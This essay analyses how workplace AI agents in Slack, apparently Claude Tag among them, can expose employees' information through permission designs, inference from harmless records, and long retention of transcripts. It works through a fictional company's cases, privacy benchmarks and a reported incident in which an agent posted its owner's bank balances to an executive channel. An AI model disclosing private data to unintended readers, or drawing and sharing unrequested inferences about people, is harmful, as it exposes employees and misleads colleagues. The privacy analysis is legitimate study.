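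MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee “Eavesdropping”* reports an experiment that Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management, ran at Discover Financial Services. The company had 15,000 employees and was introducing an internal social network on which colleagues could see one another's messages. According to Social Media Today, Leonardi chose two demographically similar groups, marketing and operations, and asked their members what their colleagues knew and whom they knew. Marketing then used the network for six months, while operations went without it as a comparison group. The marketing group's knowledge of who knew what improved by 31%, and its knowledge of who knew whom by 88%. The operations group didn't improve.

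In *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation*, Leonardi proposes that employees can infer what other people know by reading their messages, and who is in regular contact by seeing who writes to whom. He argues that this knowledge can reduce duplicated work if employees also learn to work in new ways. The experiment compared only two departments at one firm, so some other difference between marketing and operations could account for part of the gap. Still, it is decent evidence that people learn useful things from conversations they aren't part of, and an employer that closed its channels to be safe would lose some of that learning.

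Neither example justifies unlimited retrieval. Employees who use River know that others can see their conversations with the agent, and the lessons Shopify describes taking from the transcripts are about how to do a task. Leonardi's subjects did learn about one another as individuals, but they did so gradually, from messages their colleagues knew were visible. Neither Shopify nor Leonardi tested what happens when a manager asks for everything an employee has written about struggling with her work.

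### What "public" promised

It isn't obvious what the engineer at Pellworth agreed to when she posted in a channel that Slack calls public. "Public" could mean that anyone in the company may read the message for any reason. Slack messages have long been searchable, and she could have written to one colleague instead, so she can't claim that she expected the message to disappear.

The word could also mean that colleagues are invited to read for a purpose, either to join in if the topic interests them or to look up the answer if they run into the same problem later. This meaning fits better with why people ask for help in an open channel. They don't know who has the answer, and they hope someone they have never met will see the question. It also resembles the rule for the Academy's bulletin boards, which every cadet could see but was told to read only if necessary.

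The two meanings lead to the same conclusion about most of what an agent does. When the new employee asks why Pellworth dropped the supplier, the agent is using the channel as its members intended, only faster. The meanings differ when a question is about the engineer herself, because colleagues were invited to help with a testing tool, and collecting evidence about the person using it goes beyond that invitation. The second meaning is probably closer to what Pellworth's staff had in mind. Nobody has asked them, though a short survey would be an easy way to find out.

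An employer can change what "public" means for future messages by announcing the change, much as Lütke explained River to everyone at Shopify. But Lütke also says that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question. If Pellworth announced that managers may use anything in an open channel for promotion reviews, some engineers would start asking for help in direct messages, where other colleagues could no longer find the answers.

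## Whose access the agent uses and who sees the answer

Permissions are a poor guide to what people meant to share, but they keep agents away from most payroll files and private channels. How well they do this depends on whose permissions the software checks. When someone asks the agent a question in a channel with 19 members, the software could check the asker's permissions, the agent's own, or those of all 19 people who will see the answer.

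### Three arrangements

Let R(*u*) be the set of records that person *u* may open, and G(*c*) the set that an administrator has opened to the agent in channel *c*. When *u* asks a question in *c*, the agent can reach different records under each of these arrangements:

- **Borrowed access:** the agent uses the asker's permissions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, and can reach R(*u*).
- **Agent identity:** the agent holds its own accounts and permissions, which an administrator attaches to the channel. It can reach G(*c*), whoever asks.
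- **Both must allow:** the agent can reach only R(*u*) ∩ G(*c*), the records that are in both sets.

An agent with its own identity may be able to open records that the asker can't. This creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program acting for someone with fewer permissions uses its own permissions when it should use that person's. In the standard example, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

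An agent can expose restricted information even when the user means no harm. Suppose Pellworth's finance director connects the agent to the shared drive with her own login. A new engineer asks in a channel how much his team can spend on travel, and the agent answers from a draft budget that also lists salaries. The director never decided to show him that draft. Borrowed access prevents this because the agent can open only what the engineer can.

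### Five people and ten records

Suppose a private channel at Pellworth has five members, and consider ten records. An administrator has given the agent access to records 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 in this channel. Record 10 is a payroll file that none of the five members can open. The agent can open it because the administrator granted access to a whole folder.

| Asker | Borrowed access | Agent identity | Both must allow |
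|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1–8 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 1–6 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Chloe | 1–5, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Dev | 1–4, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Eli | 1–3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 1, 2 |

The borrowed-access column also lists what each person can open. Under agent identity, Eli can get answers from four records he can't open, including the payroll file. The other two arrangements prevent that.

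But all five people read the answer, and only records 1, 2 and 3 are open to all of them. If Ana asks a question under borrowed access, the agent may draw on records 4 to 8, none of which Eli can open. Requiring both permissions reduces the problem, but Ana's question can still bring records 4, 5 and 6 into the channel. Under borrowed access, the agent can reach an average, across the five askers, of 2.6 records that at least one reader can't open. The average is 4 under agent identity and 1.8 when both permissions are required.

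None of the three arrangements checks the readers. If an answer draws on a set of records *S* and goes to an audience *A*, the check would be

*S* ⊆ ⋂ R(*u*), taken over every *u* in *A*.

The check passes only if every reader can open every source. In Anthropic's product-launch example, all 19 members of the channel could already read the threads the agent used, but the agent also read a launch plan through the channel's connection to Google Drive. If each member independently had a 95% chance of having access to the plan, the chance that all 19 had access would be 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The real figure is probably higher because colleagues in one channel tend to have similar access, but it falls with every person who joins.

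Permission to read a source doesn't settle whether an answer is appropriate, so an answer that passes the check may still be inappropriate. Some answers that fail it are appropriate. For example, Pellworth's team leaders may properly learn when a colleague will be away, even though none of them can open the message in which he told his manager. A person who knows the situation can make that exception. Software that has only the permissions can't distinguish the dates, which are fine to share, from the diagnosis, which isn't, so it can rely on an answer being safe only if every reader could have opened each source.

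The check also leaves the agent only three usable records out of ten, or two if the administrator's grant applies as well. One way to avoid this is to answer in private, because the asker is then the only reader and borrowed access always passes. Ana could use all eight of her records, but her colleagues would learn nothing from the exchange. Shopify made its agent work only in open channels so that colleagues could learn from such exchanges.

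### Claude Tag's channel identities

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, is a well-documented example of agent identity. In channels it uses service accounts, which an administrator sets up for the software rather than for a person. Anthropic says, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Claude can therefore read and summarize a document in a channel if the channel's connection can open it, even if the asker's own account can't.

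Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two main reasons for this design. Agents increasingly work after the person who asked has gone, because they schedule tasks for later and respond to events overnight. Several people can also steer one task. In the launch example, a few minutes after the first request, a second employee tells the agent to include some vendor quotes. Anthropic argues that no single person's permissions would always be right. With this design, an administrator can also end the agent's access everywhere by revoking one identity, and each connected system logs the agent's actions under the agent's own account.

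The first reason counts strongly against borrowed access, because a weekly report shouldn't stop or change when the employee who set it up moves to another department. The second is weaker, because when several people steer a task and read its results, the software could check the access of all of them. The objection to checking everyone is that the agent would give fewer useful answers.

The security company Tenable examined the design soon after its release and reported in *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) that nothing links a request to what the person who typed it may open in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration makes that link because it acts with each user's login. Tenable also points out that the design offers some protection, since people can't bring their own privileges into the channel. In the Pellworth example, Ana's access to records 7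 and 8 makes no difference under agent identity, so her questions can't expose them.

Tenable reported its observations to Anthropic, which explained the access model and passed on the comments about how administrators set it up. Both companies treat channel-wide access as the intended design. There is arguably no confused deputy problem when an administrator wants everyone in a channel to be able to use a repository through the agent, but there is one when the grant gives broader access than the administrator realized. This can happen in at least two ways.

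An agent's access can depend on whose login connects it to a service. Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, Claude uses the credential of whichever administrator connected them. Anthropic tells administrators to connect a dedicated account instead of a personal one, because everyone in the relevant channels can use whatever the connected account can access. Pellworth's finance director would have avoided the salary leak by following this advice.

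When an agent's access is attached to a channel, the channel's membership determines who can use that access. Most workspaces let any employee join an open channel, so access attached to one is effectively open to the whole company. Whoever approves channel invitations also decides who can reach records, perhaps without knowing it. Tenable recommends reviewing a channel's members and its agent's access together.

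Anthropic separates channels to limit the damage. Each private channel has its own identity, while the open channels in a workspace share one. An agent in a private legal channel can therefore read contracts that the same product can't reach in an engineering channel. Anthropic also says that administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has. This rule works in the example above, because everyone else can open all of Eli's records. It would fail in a channel with only Chloe and Dev. Dev can open fewer records than Chloe, so the agent would get Dev's access, which includes record 7, and that record is closed to Chloe. The administrator would instead have to limit the agent to records that every member can open, and update that list whenever someone joins. Even then, if Eli joined last, he could scroll back and read an answer drawn from record 4 that was safe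 to post before he joined.

Claude Tag can normally search for messages in open channels it hasn't joined, but Anthropic disables that search in channels that include guests, so in at least this case its reach depends on who is present. Outside that case, people can easily move an answer to a larger audience. For example, someone in an engineering channel can ask Claude to post a thread summary in the announcements channel. Claude adds a line to the post with its source and the person it was sent for, which lets readers trace the post but doesn't limit who sees it.

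### Personal connectors in a channel

Since September 2026, according to *Claude Tag*, an independent set of notes on the product, Claude has also been able to use an employee's personal connectors (their own links to services such as email and a calendar) for requests the employee makes in a channel. Anthropic's statement in June that a shared channel would never become "a side door into someone's private documents" is therefore no longer quite true, because it relied on no personal logins being involved.

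Anthropic controls whose access Claude uses and who sees the results. Suppose an employee asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour on Thursday. Claude shows a prompt that only she can see, asking whether it may use her connectors. She can refuse, allow it, or allow it on condition that she approves every result before Claude posts it. A colleague who makes the same request can't use her calendar. If she allows it without requiring approval, Claude posts most results directly and holds back those that a check flags as sensitive. The check looks for medical information, pay, performance records, layoffs and unannounced plans, among other things.

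Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and says it doesn't account for whether others in the channel have the same access as the asker. In contextual integrity terms, it covers the type of information but not the recipient. It would therefore block a salary figure from a channel where everyone works on payroll, and it could let through an ordinary-looking project file that two of the readers aren't allowed to open. The employee can account for the recipients when she approves the result, provided she remembers who is in the channel. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can require this approval for every result, but those on its Team plan can't. Neither plan has a setting that turns the feature off for channels.

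Anthropic has also announced plans for the third arrangement, in which Claude would act only when both the channel's profile and the requesting user's permissions allow it. Tenable says this will be optional. It would solve the confused deputy problem for companies that turn it on. But it would check only the permissions of the person asking, so Ana could still bring records 4, 5 and 6 into a channel where Eli reads the answer.

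### Notes that outlive their channel's openness

The same comparison of sources and readers applies to the workspace notes that Claude Tag writes from open channels and reads everywhere. Sharing a note this widely seems reasonable when Claude writes it, since anyone in the workspace could have read the conversation. If the company later makes the channel private, fewer people can read the conversation, but the note is still available to everyone who had access to it before.

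A channel's own notes, by contrast, stay with it when it switches between public and private, and Claude keeps reading and adding to them. This suits a channel that becomes private, but it is riskier when a private channel becomes public, because anyone in a channel can ask for its notes. If Pellworth opened up a private channel in which three managers had discussed a colleague's workload, anyone who joined could ask what Claude remembered from before the change.

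Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) promised that a model set up for sales would not pass on memories to one set up for engineering. That holds for private channels and for channel notes. But if the sales team works in an open channel, Claude may decide that something said there applies to the whole company and save it as a workspace note, which it will then read in the engineering channel. Most such notes are probably mundane, but the agent often decides what counts as company-wide.

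Employees can reasonably complain that they can't tell what any such memory contains about them. Anthropic's answer is that people can have a channel's notes listed and corrected. That works for a wrong deadline or an outdated owner, but it helps less with a note about a person, because Anthropic organizes the memory by channel. To find out what the agent had written about him, an employee would have to ask in every channel he belongs to, and he couldn't ask in private channels he isn't in. Later readers can also change a note, even if they weren't in the original conversation. The retrieval system's designers have to decide whether a note should carry the same limits as its source.

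### A bank balance in the executive channel

An agent can share information with the wrong people even when it has no more access than the person it serves. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports technology founder Shane Mac's account of one such incident in autumn 2026. Mac had connected Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, to his bank account. The agent posted a monthly financial audit under Mac's name in his company's Slack channel for executives, showing his personal balances and itemized spending. When Mac complained, the agent took the blame and said it would delete the post if it was still up.

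Published explanations of the leak differ. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, says it came after several agents shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian summary, attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. Both could be right. The shared computer might explain how an agent working in Slack could reach the balances, and the mix-up of names might explain why the audit went to that channel.

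SpaceXAI's launch post, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), recommends this kind of teamwork. It describes staff who run several Bots at once, with a "chief of staff" managing specialists in areas such as expenses and recruiting. Splitting work among specialists can protect information if each one sees only what it needs, but that protection is lost if they all keep their files in the same place. Claude Tag, by comparison, gives each thread a separate working environment.

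Mac was entitled to see his own balance and to post in the channel, so this wasn't a confused deputy, and checking his permissions would have approved both steps. The post would have been stopped by a check on whether everyone in the channel could open his bank account, because the other executives couldn't. The story rests on one man's description and his screenshots, and it involves a personal agent rather than one installed by an employer. But an employee's agent at work may also have permission to read something private and to post somewhere public.

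### Whether a machine's reading is a flow

An agent may read 14 threads and use only two of them. If an information flow needs a recipient, it isn't obvious that anyone has received the other 12 threads.

One view is that nobody has been told anything when only the agent has read a message. Spam filters have read everyone's email for decades, and few people would say they have told the filter their news. If Pellworth's agent reads the sick employee's message while looking for something else and leaves it out as irrelevant, none of his colleagues knows more than before. On this view only the answer matters, and the employer can let the agent read widely as long as it is careful about what it includes in the answer.

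A record can affect an answer without appearing in it. Suppose a team leader asks which of two engineers should run a project that involves a lot of travel. The agent has read about one engineer's illness and recommends the other, citing only the other's experience. The answer doesn't reveal the illness, but the illness may be why the first engineer didn't get the project, and he can't dispute a reason that nobody mentioned.

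In computer security, information flows from a record to an output if changing the record, with everything else held fixed, could change the output. The diagnosis therefore partly reached the team leader, because an engineer without the diagnosis might have got the recommendation. The message that the agent read and ignored didn't flow to anyone. Information can also flow through a refusal. When Copilot declined to disclose what it had found about "Project Bunny", the user still learned that there was something to find.

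This seems the better test for an employer because it depends on effects on people, not on whether a model can be said to know things. But it is hard to apply after the fact. To find out whether the illness affected the answer, someone would have to run the question again without that message, probably several times, since a model's answers vary. This isn't necessary if the agent never retrieved the message.

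### The vendor as a recipient

The text an agent reads also goes to the servers that run its model, which usually belong to another company. That company becomes a lasting recipient if it stores the text. Slack says its search model keeps nothing, whereas Anthropic stores Claude Tag's transcripts, which include messages from everyone in the conversation, even guests. If someone edits a message in a thread where Claude is working, the transcript includes both the old and new wording.

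A stored copy is a flow in the ordinary sense even if no one at the vendor opens it, because someone there could. That alone doesn't make it a breach, since employees already know, if they think about it, that Slack stores their messages. Whether it is a breach depends largely on the transmission principle. Anthropic says that it holds other people's messages as the customer's data, which makes it more like a firm that stores a company's filing boxes than a colleague who overhears a conversation. If a vendor used the same transcripts for its own purposes, the sender, recipient and content would be unchanged, but the flow would need a new justification.

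The copy also gives the employer another way to read what its staff wrote. Claude Tag's administrators have no page that shows the individual messages people send to Claude, but an Enterprise customer can read session transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company's own software fetch records for audits. Anthropic stores one-to-one conversations with Claude as transcripts too, so an employee who asks the agent in one how much sick leave he can take shouldn't assume that his employer can't read the question.

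## Combining records that were harmless apart

In the departure case, the agent's answer could pass even a check that every reader can open every source. Suppose the employee asked about her unused holiday in an open channel for personnel questions, handed over her two projects in their own open channels, and declined the meetings in a calendar that all her colleagues can see. The colleague planning next year's work could have opened all of these records himself. But the agent told him that she is probably about to resign, which is not in any of them.

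### Aggregation and inference

The agent combined several records about the same person, which is aggregation. It then drew a conclusion that appears in none of them, which is inference.

Database researchers studied aggregation and inference long before language models existed. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives an example of aggregation in which a list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless, but pairing each name with a salary is sensitive. Inference also draws on the reader's reasoning and general knowledge. Missing data can be a clue too, such as when someone has accepted no meetings after 14 March.

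Combining harmless records can reveal sensitive information without anyone breaking through a security mechanism. Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that people would reason only from what was in the database, but Ashby and colleagues point out that real readers use much more. An agent does too, because its language model supplies a good deal of general knowledge about how people behave before they leave a job.

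*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) puts the problem formally. An agent has authorized access to the records *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ and combines them into a result *r*:

*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ) → *r*

The permissions don't determine whether the person asking is authorized to have *r*, because administrators set them for records, and *r* didn't exist until the agent produced it. The paper describes the problem as unsolved in the general case.

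In the five-part form of contextual integrity, the flow at Pellworth is

(the agent, the planner, the employee, intention to resign, no agreed terms).

The agent is the sender only in the sense that it wrote the answer, and no person chose to share the information in it. The employee told the personnel department about her holiday, her teammates about the projects and the organizers about the meetings. She could set terms for each of those messages, but not for the conclusion the agent drew from them, which she had never stated.

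### Which norms apply to a conclusion

In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. For example, the retailer Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Companies often reason that if they hold such records legitimately, they may use whatever they can work out from them.

She rejects this and argues that the evaluator has to judge the flow of the derived information separately. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought without accepting that it knows they are pregnant. Someone's weight and exercise habits may properly go to a fitness service, while a diagnosis of heart disease comes under medical confidentiality, even if the service could predict the disease from the habits. The strict norm for the derived information doesn't automatically apply to the records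 behind it either, or every purchase of vitamins would be a medical secret.

She compares combining harmless records to making a fertilizer bomb from legal, useful components. In 2011 the US government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register, but it did not propose banning the fertilizer. A comparable rule for an agent would keep each record accessible but limit how many records about one person the agent may combine.

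This argument changes the analysis of the departure case. Even if Pellworth's staff have no norm about software that infers resignations, they very likely have one about resignations. An employee tells her manager when she is ready, and they agree on how to tell everyone else. If that norm applies however someone learns the news, the agent's answer is a prima facie breach of it.

The answer also does badly when the evaluator considers interests and purposes. The employee could lose a pay rise or an interesting project, possibly before she has made up her mind. The planner gains some warning, but he could get reliable dates by asking people. If staff learn that asking about holiday can start a rumour, some will stop asking.

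### How three weak clues add up

The agent's conclusion may also be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how confident the three clues should make anyone. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (how common the clue is if true / how common it is if false)

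Suppose that 8 of Pellworth's 400 employees (2%) are about to resign at any given time. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Clue | Among those about to resign | Among everyone else | Ratio | Chance from this clue alone | Chance after adding this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about unused holiday | 40% | 10% | 4 | 8% | 8% |
| Hands over two projects | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% | 33% |
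| Declines every meeting after one date | 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% | 83% |

The starting odds are 2/98. Multiplying by 4, 6 and 10 gives odds of about 4.9, or a probability of 83%. No single clue raises the probability above 17%, so anyone who saw only one of these records would have been right to think little of it.

Ashby and colleagues describe a "probabilistic inference channel", which exists when the likelihood of an unauthorized inference exceeds an acceptable limit. If Pellworth set that limit at 50%, the three records together would exceed it, though each alone would be well within it.

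However, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent among people who are about to resign, and also among people who aren't. They probably aren't independent in the second group, because someone preparing for parental leave or an operation may do all three things. Suppose 6 employees are about to start a long leave and are as likely as the leavers to show each clue, while the rates for the other 386 stay the same. The expected number of people showing all three clues is then:

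- about to resign: 8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.96
- about to start a long leave: 6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.72
- everyone else: 386 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19

The chance that the employee is resigning falls to 0.96 / 1.87, or about 51%. An agent that answered "probably about to resign" would be wrong nearly half the time, and most of its mistakes would be about people who were pregnant, were ill or had some other reason for a long absence.

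A language model doesn't normally do this calculation before it writes "probably", so its wording may be more or less confident than the evidence justifies, and the planner can't tell which.

### The perceptive colleague

A natural objection is that an observant colleague could have worked out the same thing. Suppose he took over one of her projects, noticed that she had declined his meetings and remembered her question about holiday. Most people wouldn't say he had wronged her by guessing.

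The objection is right that inference isn't wrong in itself. An agent that could never draw conclusions would only do what a search engine does, more slowly. The agent may also have to combine several threads to work out the reason for dropping the supplier, and nobody minds that.

But the colleague had to come across all three clues. If each had reached a random 40 of the 400 employees, an average of 0.4 people would have seen all three. The same few teammates would probably see all of them, and those teammates have more reason than most to know about her plans. They may also know that she is pregnant, and so avoid the mistake. The agent makes the guess available to anyone who asks, so practical obscurity is lost again, this time for a connection between records.

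The comparison also fails to distinguish noticing something from telling someone. A tactful colleague who guessed would keep it to himself or ask her. If he told whoever was planning next year's work, people would call it gossip. The agent's answer is like telling the planner. Nissenbaum argues that being able to extract information doesn't justify extracting it.

The objection is stronger when the person asking already knows the clues. If the employee's manager arranged both handovers and sees her calendar every day, he could easily have guessed most of what the agent tells him. The agent still shouldn't present a guess as a finding.

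### Why checking each record misses this

A filter that checks one record at a time would pass the holiday question, the handovers and the declined meetings, because each is harmless on its own. It also couldn't have marked the first record as risky when the employee wrote it, since the other two didn't exist yet.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user gives an assistant the date of an appointment and, in another session, the code used to book it. A public directory later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment, and the assistant may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

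The test has 288 invented histories of this kind. Three models checked that no single session gave the secret away, and at least two of them had to be able to work it out from the whole history. Six memory systems then wrote notes from the sessions and retrieved up to five notes for a later task. The model doing the task, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, was told not to volunteer private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, it still stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts. It did so in 22.9% of cases when given the full conversations, and in none when given no history.

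The model revealed secrets less often overall when it worked from notes than from the original conversations, partly because some of the necessary facts never reached it. But every memory system had cases in which the model revealed a secret when given the notes and not when given the original conversations, and one system had 15. Writing notes can evidently make a connection easier to state, which matters for any limits an employer puts on derived notes.

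In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked records with unrelated labels, and looked only at cases where the service, the place and the date were all still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. Both the links and the facts therefore contributed to the leaks. The links are hard to remove in a workplace because every message carries its author's name.

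Limiting the model to a single retrieved record stopped the disclosures in both systems. It also reduced the share of completed tasks, from 20.1% to 13.2% in one and from 18.1% to 16.0% in the other.

Dividing the records among several agents doesn't reliably protect private information either. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent holds only part of the information and gives answers that are harmless alone, but someone who collects the answers can still infer private facts.

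Checking the final answer for forbidden words has a different weakness, because a reader can infer a secret that the answer never states. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models reply to routine requests, such as a hotel booking, on behalf of users whose records indicated a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model read only the reply and guessed the user's secret. For example, a reply might never mention diabetes but ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

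When given a prompt about privacy, three recent models named the secret in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, the second model's top three guesses included the secret for at least one of five replies. These figures exclude correct guesses the second model would have made anyway, which Huang and colleagues estimated from replies written without the sensitive records.

At Pellworth, an agent might leave out the sick employee's diagnosis but tell the team leaders to keep his Tuesday mornings free for treatment. In the departure case, telling the planner to "check with her about anything after 14 March" would strongly hint that she is leaving. Advising the planner to confirm next year's dates with everyone on the team would reveal nothing about her.

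Both tests use invented personal histories, not an organization's chats and calendars. Fu and colleagues tested an office setting, but they wrote each sensitive item to be complete in itself, so their test doesn't measure whether an agent can combine harmless records to infer something sensitive. None of these results shows how often an agent would infer a resignation or an illness from real workplace records.

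### How disclosures build up

An agent can also reveal information a little at a time. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how disclosures accumulate when a model with a persistent memory does many tasks for the same person. The test used ten invented people, each with about 147 recorded facts and about 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labelled the facts while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the test used only the labels all three agreed on.

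A fact counts as a violation if the model reveals it even once in a task where it should have withheld it. If the chance of this is *p* in each message, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* independent messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 1% chance of a violation in each message becomes a 33% chance of at least one over 40 messages. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% of facts after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it did each task five times. In one message to a personnel department about benefits, the model under test included the case number of the user's divorce.

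Across eight models, the rate over five runs ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, but GPT-4o also conveyed only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are dated. The rate will probably still grow with use in newer models, because that follows from the arithmetic unless *p* is practically zero. GPT-5's violations also increased as Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate facts to its memory, and an organization-wide memory grows every day.

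This is evidence about accumulation, not inference. The model that judged the messages counted a fact only if the message stated it outright and in full, so it would have missed the refrigerator for medical supplies. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that missing labels make the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may be for facts on which the three imagined people disagreed.

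### Averages that reveal one person

Employers often report only on groups to avoid exposing individuals. Software that analyses pay, staff surveys or working hours may hide figures for any group below a minimum size, such as five. The minimum must be more than two, because in a pair each person can subtract their own value from the total to find the other's.

A minimum size isn't enough if groups overlap. Suppose a manager at Pellworth asks the agent for the average salary in a team of five and gets £52,000. A new engineer joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the average for all six is £54,000. Both groups are large enough, but the newcomer's salary is

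6 × £54,000 − 5 × £52,000 = £324,000 − £260,000 = £64,000.

The manager may have wanted only an up-to-date figure. Rounding each average to the nearest £100 barely helps, because the result would still be within £550 of the true salary.

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, give the example of a department with one female professor, whose salary anyone can find by subtracting the men's total from the department's. One remedy they describe is to refuse queries about very large groups as well as very small ones. In a company of 400 with a minimum group size of five, the software would then refuse queries about more than 395 people. This prevents someone from comparing the whole company with everyone but one person, but they could still compare a group of six with five of its members to learn about the sixth.

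Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that when a database requires each query to cover a minimum number of records, people can almost always get around the limit by combining suitable queries.

The software could instead keep a log of its answers and refuse a new average that would expose someone when combined with an old one. But two managers could each get one of the averages and compare them in person. The software could also add random error to each average. If each could be off by up to £1,000, the manager would still have a usable figure for the team, but his estimate of the newcomer's pay could be off by as much as £11,000.

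These methods work for numbers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts the comparison between databases and agents in principle, but notes that logging queries and adding noise don't carry over directly to agents that combine many kinds of records by reasoning in ordinary language. Pellworth can add a little noise to an average salary and still use the figure for planning, but altering the record of a declined meeting would make the calendar wrong.

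## Conversations kept longer than speakers expected

The clues in the departure case were recent, but an agent searching an organization-wide memory can find conversations from years ago just as easily. Suppose a designer and an engineer at Pellworth argued about a late release in a transcribed planning meeting. The designer said she would never trust the engineer with a deadline again, and he replied that her designs had caused the delay. They apologized to each other over lunch that week. Three years later, a new team leader asks the agent for background on the team before her first individual meetings with her staff. The agent describes the quarrel and quotes both remarks.

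Her question was reasonable and the quotations may be accurate, but the answer misleads her because the software transcribed the argument but not the conversation at lunch.

### The audience three years later

When the designer spoke, she was talking to colleagues who knew why the release was late. In five-part form, the flow was

(designer, colleagues in the meeting, the engineer, criticism of his work, to settle a dispute about the release)

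and it has become

(the agent, the new team leader, the engineer, criticism of his work, no agreed terms).

Suppose 15% of Pellworth's staff leave each year and the company replaces them. After three years, about 39% of the staff (1 − 0.85³), or roughly 154 people, will have joined since the meeting. If the designer and the engineer are each as likely to leave as anyone else, the chance that both still work there is about 38% (0.85⁶). So the agent can repeat the quarrel to many people who weren't there, often when at least one of the two has left and can't explain it.

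The people who stay may have new roles. If the engineer now manages the designer, her old remark could damage their relationship in a way it couldn't have when they were equals. People will read a complaint about a customer differently once that customer is suing. And if another company buys Pellworth, its managers may get the transcripts too, though nobody in the meeting had ever worked for them.

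A transmission principle can include a time limit, and people often assume one without stating it. The designer's colleagues needed to hear her complaint to decide what to do about the release. Once they had decided, she could reasonably have expected them to forget it, as people do with most complaints.

### Recording, retention, search and notes

Four things that people often confuse determine whether the team leader can learn of the quarrel. Recording creates the transcript. Retention means that Pellworth still has it three years later, and searchability means that the agent can find it. The quarrel can also survive in a derived note, such as "design and engineering clash over deadlines", after Pellworth has deleted the transcript. An employer can decide each of these separately:

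| What Pellworth does with the meeting | Transcript exists after three years | Agent can search it | Agent's notes may mention the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't record it | No | No | Only if someone wrote about it elsewhere |
| Deletes the transcript after 90 days but keeps the notes | No | No | Yes |
| Moves the transcript to an archive closed to the agent | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent wrote them earlier |
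| Keeps everything in the agent's index | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deleting the transcript but keeping the note can make things worse, because nobody can then check the note. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and corporate communication, warns that changing "does" to "doesn't" can dramatically alter the meaning of a conversation. Without the transcript, the engineer could say that the note was wrong but couldn't show it.

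A simple rule would be to delete a note as soon as any of its sources expires:

expiry(note) = the earliest expiry among its sources.

A note drawn from a contract kept for seven years and a chat kept for 90 days would then last 90 days. This protects the chat, but Pellworth could lose its note on why it dropped the supplier because one source was a casual thread. The agent could preserve more by rewriting the note from the remaining sources, if it had recorded which source supported which statement.

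Deletion can't remove every copy of a conversation. The note-taking company Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that data can't be extracted from a model once training is complete, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

### How meeting transcription spread

A few years ago, a meeting usually left behind only the notes that someone chose to take. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that the world market for AI note-taking was worth $450 million in 2023 and will reach $2.5 billion by 2033. Otter.ai, one of the larger suppliers, has more than 25 million users. These figures don't measure the share of work meetings that are transcribed, but the software is becoming easier to use and harder to notice. In March 2026, Salesforce announced that Slackbot, the assistant in Slack, would listen to meetings through a computer's own audio,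 with no visible bot joining the call (Barry, *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?*).

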